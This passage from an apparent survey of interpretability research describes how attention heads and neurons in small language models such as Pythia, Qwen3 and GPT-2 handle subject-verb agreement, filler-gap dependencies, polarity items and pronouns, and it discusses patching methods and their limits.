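A researcher who scanned the model at step 2,000 would have identified head 15.7 as the agreement head and probably ignored head 13.7. The same scan at the end of training gives nearly the opposite result.

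The change also affects how the signal reaches the verb. Layer 15 is the last layer of Pythia-1B, and its MLP runs in parallel with its heads, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after head 15.7. That head must therefore write a vector that already favours the right verb. The output of head 13.7 can still pass through the MLPs in layers 14 and 15, which can turn a general signal for number into a preference for particular verbs. Path patching from 13.7 to the logits with the MLPs frozen would miss this part of its effect.

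Yao and colleagues also patched only the information that each head brings from one earlier word. Early in training, heads 15.7 and 15.2 got the number almost entirely from the subject noun. In the final model, patching what head 13.7 brings from the subject had 38% of the effect of swapping the subject itself, and patching what it brings from the preposition had 18%. Yao and colleagues label these figures as shares of the head's own effect, but they match its whole-head scores only if they are sufficiency scores. The preposition is the same in both prompts, so an earlier head must have copied the subject's number to the preposition's position.

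### Tracing neurons to heads

The neurons that handle the subject's number changed less than the heads did. Yao and colleagues used a gradient method to rank the MLP neurons at the subject noun, then counted how many top-ranked neurons they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B the count fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. These counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

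The next question was which head each neuron acts through. Yao and colleagues answered it with a method similar to path patching. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the partner prompt and measured the sufficiency. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's connection from that word to the last word at its clean value. Any effect that disappears must have passed through that head:

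$$\text{RSuff}_{n\to h}=\text{Suff}(n)-\text{Suff}(n;\,\text{block}(h))$$

Here $n$ is the neuron and $h$ is the head. Suppose the agreement gap is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a difference of 7. Swapping the neuron lowers the gap to 2.8, so its sufficiency is 0.7/7, or 10%. With the connection through 13.7 held at its clean value, the same swap lowers the gap only to 3.29, a sufficiency of 3%. The route through 13.7 accounts for 7 of the neuron's 10 percentage points. If holding 15.7 instead leaves a sufficiency of 8%, that head accounts for 2 points, and the remaining point comes from other routes.

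For neurons at the last word, which come after the head, they reversed the test. They swapped the head's output, then repeated the swap with a neuron restored to its clean activation. If restoring the neuron reduces the head's sufficiency from 68% to 60%, 8 percentage points of the head's effect pass through that neuron.

In this test, the change travels along every route except the chosen one, whereas path patching sends it along only that route. The two methods agree when the routes' effects are additive, but may disagree otherwise. In the earlier ReLU example, blocking the path through head B attributes an effect of 1.5 to it, while patching that path alone gives 2.5.

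Yao and colleagues applied the test to the 32 top-ranked neurons at each checkpoint, taken from the subject, the preposition and the last word. Early in training, the neurons they could trace to either head acted mainly through 15.7. Many of those before layer 13 then acted through both heads, and by the end most of the traced neurons were connected to 13.7. This can happen without much change in a neuron's own weights, because its output stays in the residual stream, where 13.7 can start using a signal that 15.7 already used.

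### One head and 18 neurons

For the final version of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit with three stages:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 process the subject's number at the subject noun.
2. Head 13.7 moves the number to the last word.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 affect the choice of verb, three favouring the correct form and five the wrong one.

The ten subject neurons mainly detect plurals. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. These neurons respond to singular subjects much as they do to words that are not nouns. Plural is the marked case for them, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 might treat plural verbs as the default. The neurons at the last word are more balanced between singular and plural. One in layer 14 is active after plural subjects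 and promotes *are*, *were* and *have*, while another is active after singular subjects and promotes *is*, *was* and *has*.

The whole circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Testing head 13.7 together with every MLP neuron at the same stages raised these scores only slightly, to 83% and 88%, even though it included about 6,000 times as many neurons.

But head 13.7 alone is already 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. The combined scores are also weak evidence about the ten subject neurons, because both tests overwrite the output of 13.7 and those neurons can no longer affect the verb through that head. The routing test and the experiments that patch only the subject neurons are better evidence for their role.

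The circuit's necessity scores held up about as well as the sufficiency scores given earlier when the researchers tested sentence structures they had not used to find the circuit. Necessity was 86% for subject relative clauses ("The guard that liked the doctor"), 76% for object relative clauses ("The guard that the doctor liked") and 67% with no distractor. It was 73% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, half with singular subjects. Yao and colleagues changed past-tense verbs in these sentences to the present where necessary and wrote the partner sentences by hand, so the contrasts are artificial even though the text is natural.

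They also took the circuit's activations from one structure and inserted them into another. Activations from relative clauses had sufficiencies of 95% and 97% in prompts with prepositional phrases. This is stronger evidence of a shared signal than finding that the same components matter in both structures. Activations from prompts like "The guard", where grammatical number does not have to move to a later word, had a lower sufficiency of 59%.

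The circuit swap failed most clearly when an adverb preceded the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model still slightly preferred the original verb after the swap, so most of the information about number must have reached the verb by other routes. Adding an adjective or an opening phrase didn't cause this problem.

### A single direction inside head 13.7

Head 13.7 produces 256 numbers at each word before its output matrix maps them into the residual stream. Yao and colleagues looked for a single direction among these that carries the subject's number. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction $v$ so that swapping only the component along it between partner prompts changes the model's preferred verb. To test whether the direction is necessary, they replaced that component with its average and left everything else alone:

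$$x'=x+\big(\langle\bar{x},v\rangle-\langle x,v\rangle\big)v$$

Here $x$ is the head's 256 numbers on one prompt, $\bar{x}$ is their average over many prompts, $v$ is a unit vector, and the angle brackets denote dot products.

| Part of head 13.7 changed | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The trained direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

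High scores for the trained direction are partly expected, since it was selected for its effect on the verb. The last row is more informative: replacing everything else in the head's output with an average slightly strengthened the preference for the correct verb, so the rest of the output is not needed for agreement on these prompts. This increase also explains how one direction can score higher than the whole head.

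The result resembles the single direction for grammatical number that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B, although they did not train that direction to change the verb. Two models from different families therefore seem to transmit number through a nearly one-dimensional signal.

### What the small circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues selected the circuit partly by hand. They started with neurons that the gradient method ranked highly, added a few that wrote in the direction they had identified for grammatical number, and removed three of the resulting 21 because these made little difference. They acknowledge that a smaller or better-performing circuit may exist.

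Yao and colleagues also do not consider the circuit the complete agreement mechanism. Head 15.2 provides a second, weaker route, with a score of 14.2% at the end of training, and the circuit leaves out the neurons at the preposition and the first MLP, in layer 0. Replacing that MLP's output at the subject with an average raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, whereas doing the same in layer 5 made almost no difference. They suggest that layer 0 may build the representation of number and the circuit may only carry it. The loss could also have risen because later layers need other information about the noun that the replacement removed.

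These results all come from a single training run of Pythia-1B, tested only in English. Yao and colleagues repeated the head and neuron scans on other runs but did not build a similarly small circuit for any of them.

### Ten runs, ten leading heads

The ten runs of Pythia-410M use the same architecture. Their median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end of training.

| Run | Leading head at step 2,000 | Score | Leading head at step 143,000 | Score |
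|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 22.11 | 69.9% | 22.11 | 65.2% |
| Seed 1 | 19.15 | 89.9% | 19.15 | 80.7% |
| Seed 2 | 23.10 | 49.4% | 21.9 | 33.9% |
| Seed 3 | 23.11 | 55.6% | 23.0 | 52.5% |
| Seed 4 | 17.8 | 93.7% | 22.6 | 71.3% |
| Seed 5 | 20.15 | 80.4% | 20.15 | 87.6% |
| Seed 6 | 21.6 | 42.1% | 22.4 | 56.2% |
| Seed 7 | 17.3 | 68.6% | 17.3 | 50.9% |
| Seed 8 | 22.7 | 85.0% | 16.13 | 48.6% |
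| Seed 9 | 23.1 | 58.6% | 16.14 | 32.4% |

The leading head changed in six runs, and the set of three highest-scoring heads changed in all ten. The new leader was in an earlier layer in three of the six, as in Pythia-1B, and in a later layer in two. No two runs ended with the same leading head, but all the final leaders were in the last third of the network.

Seeds 3 and 4 are less typical because their training loss spiked, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000. The number of subject neurons needed to reach the 50% threshold jumped at the same points. By the end of training, seed 3's set included none of the 12 neurons it had needed at step 50,000, and seed 4's included only one of the 35 it had needed then. In most of the other runs, the important neurons largely stayed the same. The spikes cannot explain every change in leading head, since four of the six runs whose leading head changed had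 no spike.

Some of the variation between runs comes only from how heads are numbered. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so swapping all the weights of heads 22.4 and 22.11 would not change the model's behaviour. The second number in a head's label therefore can't be compared across separate runs. The layer number can, and the leading heads differed in layer too.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026) avoided the numbering problem by matching heads on their attention patterns. They retrained GPT-style models from different random starting points and found each head's closest match in the same layer of the other copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. The residual stream was more consistent between copies than the heads were. This comparison covers only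 where heads attend, so two well-matched heads could still move different information.

He and colleagues also found changes within training runs, using four tasks in Pythia-160M that included agreement. They compared successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 of 161 pairs, the checkpoints differed in how many heads had to be swapped to change the model's answer reliably. Some of these changes may be small, because a set of heads can cross the success threshold after only a slight change in its effect. One run on the name task showed a much larger change. The best single head could switch the answer on 93% of prompts at its peak but on only 29% at the end, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

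Other properties of heads are more reproducible. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every run of Pythia-14M it examined. *Position* (2026) argues that if individual units are unstable, naming a particular neuron as a feature's detector is the wrong level of description. For agreement, a better description might be "a late head that moves the subject's number to the word before the verb". A researcher can look for such a head in another run without assuming it has the same label.

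A label like 13.7 is useful for repeating an experiment, but it identifies a head in one checkpoint of one training run. Even in the same run of Pythia-1B, patching 13.7 at step 2,000 would have almost no effect on agreement. A study should therefore report the model, the training step and, where there is a choice, the random seed along with the head.

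## Filler-gap dependencies, polarity items and pronouns

Agreement is one of several ways a word can depend on a distant word. A question word can stand in for an object missing later in the sentence, *ever* needs something like a negative or a question before it, and a pronoun must match whoever it refers to. Researchers have looked for the heads behind each of these dependencies, again mostly with activation patching, so the scores are total effects unless stated otherwise.

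### Prompt pairs for gaps and polarity items

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the verb *liked* has no object after it because *who* is already its object. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty position after *liked* the gap. This sentence is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object such as *her*. The two prompts differ in one word, and the model should give a full stop a higher probability than a pronoun after the first prompt, and a lower probability after the second.

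Negative polarity items are words like *ever* and *any* that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student has ever complained" is fine, but "The student has ever complained" is not. In the first sentence, *no* is the licensor, the word that makes *ever* acceptable. Questions, conditionals and superlatives can also license polarity items.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, built pairs for seven filler-gap constructions and eight polarity constructions, including these:

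| Construction | Prompt | Replacement for the word in italics | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | The man knows *who* the teacher liked | that | Full stop or *her* |
| Cleft | It was *the man* that the boss scared | clear | Full stop or *him* |
| Pseudo-cleft | *Who* the dancer is listening to | That | *is* or *you* |
| Conditional | The host will sleep *if* the guest eats | while | *any* |
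| Superlative | This is the *fastest* kid that had liked | fast | *any* |

Some of these pairs differ in length, so Kumon and Yanaka compare positions by role, such as the filler or the verb.

Polarity items also need a different measurement from agreement. Only one of *is* and *are* can be right after "The keys to the cabinet", but *some* is often possible whether or not the context licenses *any*. Kumon and Yanaka therefore follow the probability of the polarity item alone. Let $b$ be the prompt that licenses the item $y$ and $s$ its partner, and write $b\leftarrow s$ for a run on $b$ in which one component takes its output from $s$. The score for a pair is

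$$\big[\log P(y\mid b)-\log P(y\mid b\leftarrow s)\big]+\big[\log P(y\mid s\leftarrow b)-\log P(y\mid s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of noising, and the second is the effect of denoising. Suppose *any* has a probability of 8% after the licensing prompt and 1% after its partner. If swapping one head's output lowers the 8% to 4% and raises the 1% to 2%, the score is log 2 + log 2, or 1.39. A swap that fully exchanged the two probabilities would score 2 log 8, or 4.16, so this head accounts for a third of the difference. One drawback is that the score is also positive for a head that makes every kind of object more likely, including *some*.

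For filler-gap pairs, Kumon and Yanaka include both prompts' answers, which makes the score equivalent to the usual log-odds comparison between two tokens.

### Three filler-gap heads in Pythia-1B

In Pythia-1B, patching at the last word identified the same few heads across the filler-gap constructions, notably 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. The effect of patching the residual stream at that position rose sharply around layer 7. Kumon and Yanaka infer that early MLPs process the filler, these heads move the information to the verb, and later MLPs turn it into a prediction. Pairs that test world knowledge, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", produced a different pattern, so the heads do not carry just any information over that distance.

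The result held for new vocabulary and for 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also used some of the same heads across constructions, though the important heads were in earlier layers.

Kumon and Yanaka patched whole heads, so they did not establish how heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 are connected. Heads 7.5 and 7.6 run in parallel, but either could affect the verb's position partly through 9.2. Path patching into the query, key and value of 9.2 would separate these routes.

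They also compared patching with distributed alignment search, the method Yao and colleagues used to find a direction for grammatical number in head 13.7 of the same model. Trained on one set of words and tested on another, the search gave much less consistent results than activation patching, which has no training step and so cannot overfit in this way. Applying the search to single heads, as Yao and colleagues did, brought its results closer to those from patching, but a trained direction still needs testing on words not used to train it.

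Pseudo-clefts took longer to learn than embedded questions, which are about 15 times as common in a corpus of English web text. The residual-stream scores for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000 of training, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up with the same pattern of heads.

### No common pattern for polarity items

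The polarity constructions had no such pattern. When *no* was the licensor, some contributing attention layers came earlier than in other constructions. Conditionals and superlatives differed in which attention and MLP layers scored highest at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that licensing combines syntax and meaning differently across constructions.

According to one linguistic theory, polarity items are acceptable wherever a statement about a general category implies the same statement about a narrower one. "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples", but "The student ate fruit" does not imply "The student ate apples". A model that had learned this rule might use one mechanism to recognise all such contexts, but Kumon and Yanaka's maps show no sign of a shared mechanism.

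However, the prompts could explain some of the variation. Replacing *if* with *while* changes the relation between two events, and replacing *fastest* with *fast* changes the description of a person. A head that responds to either change in meaning could affect the probability of *any* without tracking whether *any* is grammatical. The filler-gap pairs also use quite different replacements but still produced similar maps, which makes the contrast between the two phenomena more convincing. Models are also less reliable on polarity items than on agreement, and weak behaviour tends to give noisier patching scores.

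A different method gave more unified results for two other models, BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) estimated each head's average contribution to accuracy across different combinations of the other heads, then grouped the 67 BLiMP test sets by these contributions. One group contained all seven polarity sets, plus one on irregular participles.

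The two results may be compatible. Fekete and Bjerva's models received complete sentences, including *ever* or *any*, so a head that detects these words would help on many of the sets. Kumon and Yanaka's prompts stop before the polarity item, so the model has to identify the context without it. Fekete and Bjerva also trained their models to classify sentences, which could have changed how much some heads contribute.

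### Amplifying the filler-gap heads

Kumon and Yanaka next tested whether heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 affect grammar more widely by multiplying their outputs by factors from 0.8 to 2.0 and measuring Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP. They used only pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens. Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap sets or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. The improvements extended to types of gap that the researchers had not used to find the heads, such as missing subjects and gaps far from their fillers.

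Accuracy also rose noticeably in other categories, including pronoun binding, quantifiers and polarity items. In subject-verb agreement, all the improvement came from sentences with a distractor. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track sentence structure in general, rather than only fillers and gaps.

The prepositional phrases are the best evidence for this. "The guard near the doctors" contains no gap, so there is no obvious reason why a head that only matched fillers to gaps would help there. An improvement on "The guard that the doctor liked" would be weaker evidence, because a relative clause contains its own gap.

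But the lack of improvement on sentences without distractors is weak evidence, since models usually do well on them already, which leaves little room to improve. Kumon and Yanaka also report no comparison with other heads. Amplifying three arbitrary heads from the middle layers might raise some BLiMP scores too, so it is hard to know whether these three have a distinctive effect.

Different heads seem to carry the subject's number. Yao and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, head 13.7, four layers after 9.2, carries most of this information. Their prompt pairs changed only the subject's number, so they could not reveal a head that marks which noun is the subject. Perhaps heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 provide structural information that helps 13.7 collect the right number. One way to test this would be to patch between "The friend of the lawyers" and "The friend that the lawyers", because a following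 verb agrees with "friend" in the first and "lawyers" in the second. Path patching from the three heads into 13.7 could then show whether they affect agreement through that head.

### Choosing between *her* and *them*

Pronouns can refer to one person or several, and Dang and colleagues used both activation and path patching to study how Qwen3-1.7B chooses between singular and plural pronouns. Their prompts have this form:

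- "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where *them* is likely
- "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at", where *her* is more likely

This is a preference rather than a rule of grammar, because *her* is acceptable after both prompts. Dang and colleagues kept only prompts of the first kind for which the model predicted the plural pronoun. They then measured the percentage change in that pronoun's probability after each patch.

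Replacing *sister* with *bike* keeps the prompts the same length, but it changes a person to an object as well as making a group less likely. A head that responds only to whether a noun is animate would also show an effect. A second type of corrupted prompt helps because it replaces *and* with *with* and leaves both people in place. Before any patching, a statistical analysis had shown that both changes make the plural pronoun less likely.

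The search had four steps:

1. Patch the combined output of all the heads in each layer, using path patching. Only layer 23 had a direct effect on the pronoun.
2. Patch single heads, using activation patching. Heads 23.12 and 23.13 had the largest effects.
3. Patch these heads' queries at the last word, and their keys and values at *sister*. The queries had no effect, but the keys and values greatly reduced the probability of the plural pronoun.
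4. Patch the paths from earlier heads into the values at *sister*. Heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 had an effect, and 17.9 had the strongest.

This study's description of path patching is inconsistent, as explained earlier, but the results suggest that steps 1 and 2 used different interventions. Activation patching found effects in layers before layer 23 and path patching did not, which is what would happen if the researchers actually froze the later components.

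| Head | Name given by Dang and colleagues | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|
| 23.12 and 23.13 | Pronoun selection | From the last word to the people the pronoun could refer to |
| 17.9 | Plurality formation | From the last word to the whole of "Mary and her sister" |
| 13.6 | Pronoun interpretation | From a pronoun to the person it refers to, such as *he* to *John* |

The evidence is best for the pronoun selection heads, because their attention correlated with the model's choice in addition to the patching effects. The more the heads attended to *sister* compared with *Mary*, the more the model favoured *them*, with a correlation of 0.78 for head 23.12 and 0.77 for head 23.13.

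Step 3 can't establish whether the model had already represented a group at *sister* or *bike*. These are the only words that differ, so patching the keys and values there could transfer information about the word itself. Patching a key or value also affects two heads at once, because Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values. The heads that share a set are usually neighbours, such as 23.12 and 23.13.

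The account of 17.9 has a more serious problem. The head is named for where it attends from the last word of the prompt, and a head writes its output to the residual stream at the word it attends from. The output of 17.9 at the last word could affect the queries of the selection heads, but step 3 found no effect through the queries. The path in step 4 runs through the values at *sister*, so it depends on what 17.9 writes at *sister*. The head's attention from *sister* would be better evidence of what it contributes along this path.

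Head 13.6 affects the result by about 25%, but Dang and colleagues did not trace how. When they added *them* to the end of the prompt, the new pronoun attended to all of "Mary and her sister" in this head. They describe the head as a kind of map of who each pronoun refers to, and acknowledge that it may not directly contribute to predicting the next pronoun.

The attention patterns looked similar with a second sentence template and in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Medium. Dang and colleagues did not try to extract a complete circuit, so it is unknown how much of the choice these heads could explain alone. A late MLP also had a strong effect, and its role is unclear.

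### Gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small

Earlier research on pronouns, starting with Vig and colleagues, was mainly about gender. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) also looked for components behind gendered output, and Africa lists their work among the circuit studies of GPT-2. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) applied three methods to gender bias in GPT-2 small: causal mediation analysis, automated circuit discovery, and a faster method of their own that learns which components to mask. They then fine-tuned only the components they had found, to reduce the bias.

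We learn little about grammar from the components behind this bias. English allows both *he* and *she* after "The nurse said that", so a head that makes *she* more likely there reflects an association between an occupation and a gender. Reflexive pronouns are a better test because grammar often allows only one number, as in "The consultants injured themselves".

### Reflexive pronouns and circuit probing

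In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) studied reflexive pronouns and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small without patching between prompts. For one attention layer or MLP at a time, they trained a mask that switches off some columns of its weight matrices and leaves the other weights unchanged. They trained the mask to keep few columns and to make the layer's outputs cluster by whether the subject is singular or plural. The remaining columns are the proposed circuit.

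Clustering alone would show only that the columns carry information about number, so Lepori and colleagues removed those columns from the full model and checked whether it still chose the right word. A typical reflexive prompt was "The consultants that the parents loved doubted", which should continue with *themselves*, not *himself* or *herself*.

For both phenomena, the largest loss of accuracy came from the attention heads in layer 6. Accuracy also fell on prompts with two distractors, although the researchers had trained the masks on prompts with one. Removing random sets of the same number of columns did not reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a similar circuit for reflexives in layer 7 but none for subject-verb agreement, possibly because several layers in that model perform the same function.

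These results are a useful check on patching, but they differ from Africa's result for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where head 11.7 had the largest effect. The prompts may explain the difference, because Africa's simplest prompts end with the subject, whereas Lepori and colleagues always included another noun.

Heads 6.0, 6.3 and 6.7 seemed most important for both reflexives and subject-verb agreement, but the two circuits shared very few columns. A study that patched whole heads could have concluded that the model handles both kinds of agreement in the same way. The small overlap needs a baseline, however, because two masks trained separately on the *same* phenomenon might also choose different columns.

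Both probably share some earlier processing. Lepori and colleagues trained another mask to detect the number of the distractor, such as *parents* in "the farmer near the parents". In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuit was in the first MLP. Removing it reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement nearly to chance, even though the verb agrees with the other noun. The model therefore seems to compute the number of any noun in roughly the same place, before later layers determine which noun matters.

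### Do related phenomena share components?

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues asked this question across all 67 BLiMP sets in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026). Only one of their seven models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), is within the size range covered here. In this study, a unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer. For each set, they ran the model on whole sentences and selected the 1% of units whose activations at the last token best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

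Two random selections would have about 1% of their units in common. The table gives the average overlap between sets, across all seven models.

| Type of agreement | Sets of the same type | Sets of other agreement types | Sets that do not test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun (*that chair*) | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

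The different types of agreement therefore share more units with one another than with the rest of grammar. Filler-gap sets also overlapped more with one another (13.2%) than polarity sets did (6.8%), consistent with Kumon and Yanaka's results.

Part of the overlap may come from units that respond to unexpected words rather than to agreement specifically. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units that distinguished ordinary sentences from ones where they had replaced a noun or verb without breaking any grammatical rule. These units had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the 15.3% between pronoun agreement and the other types. They also measured the units at the end of the sentence, after any error, so a selected unit could respond to the error without helping the model predict the right word.

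Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the phenomenon used to select them by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in one model and only 0.8 in another. This shows that the units matter for that phenomenon, at least in some models, but it does not show that two phenomena depend on the same units. Showing that would require ablating units selected with one phenomenon and testing the model on the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational and say that the role of the shared units needs further causal tests.

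Even a causal test of shared units or heads leaves open whether the model does the same thing with them. Suppose that a head writes two numbers. One, $u$, is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The other, $w$, is 1 if a filler still needs a gap and −1 if not. One later neuron uses $u$ to choose the verb, and a different neuron uses $w$ to choose between a full stop and a pronoun:

$$\Delta_{\text{verb}}=2u,\qquad \Delta_{\text{gap}}=2w$$

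Activation patching with an agreement pair flips $u$ and lowers $\Delta_{\text{verb}}$ by 4. With a filler-gap pair, it flips $w$ and lowers $\Delta_{\text{gap}}$ by 4. The head looks equally important for both phenomena, although the two computations share only their location. Path patching from the head to the first neuron would lower only $\Delta_{\text{verb}}$, and path patching to the second neuron would lower only $\Delta_{\text{gap}}$, each by 4.

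A shared path is better evidence than a shared head because the same sender has to affect the same receiver for both phenomena. It is not conclusive, since two different signals could travel between the same components. Swapping activations between phenomena would test this directly. For example, a researcher could take a head's output at the end of "The consultants near the parent", which needs a plural verb, and insert it at the end of "The consultant near the parent injured". If the model then preferred *themselves* to *himself* and *herself*, the same plural signal would work for both verbs and reflexives. Yao and colleagues made such swaps between relative clauses and prepositional phrases, but only within subject-verb agreement.
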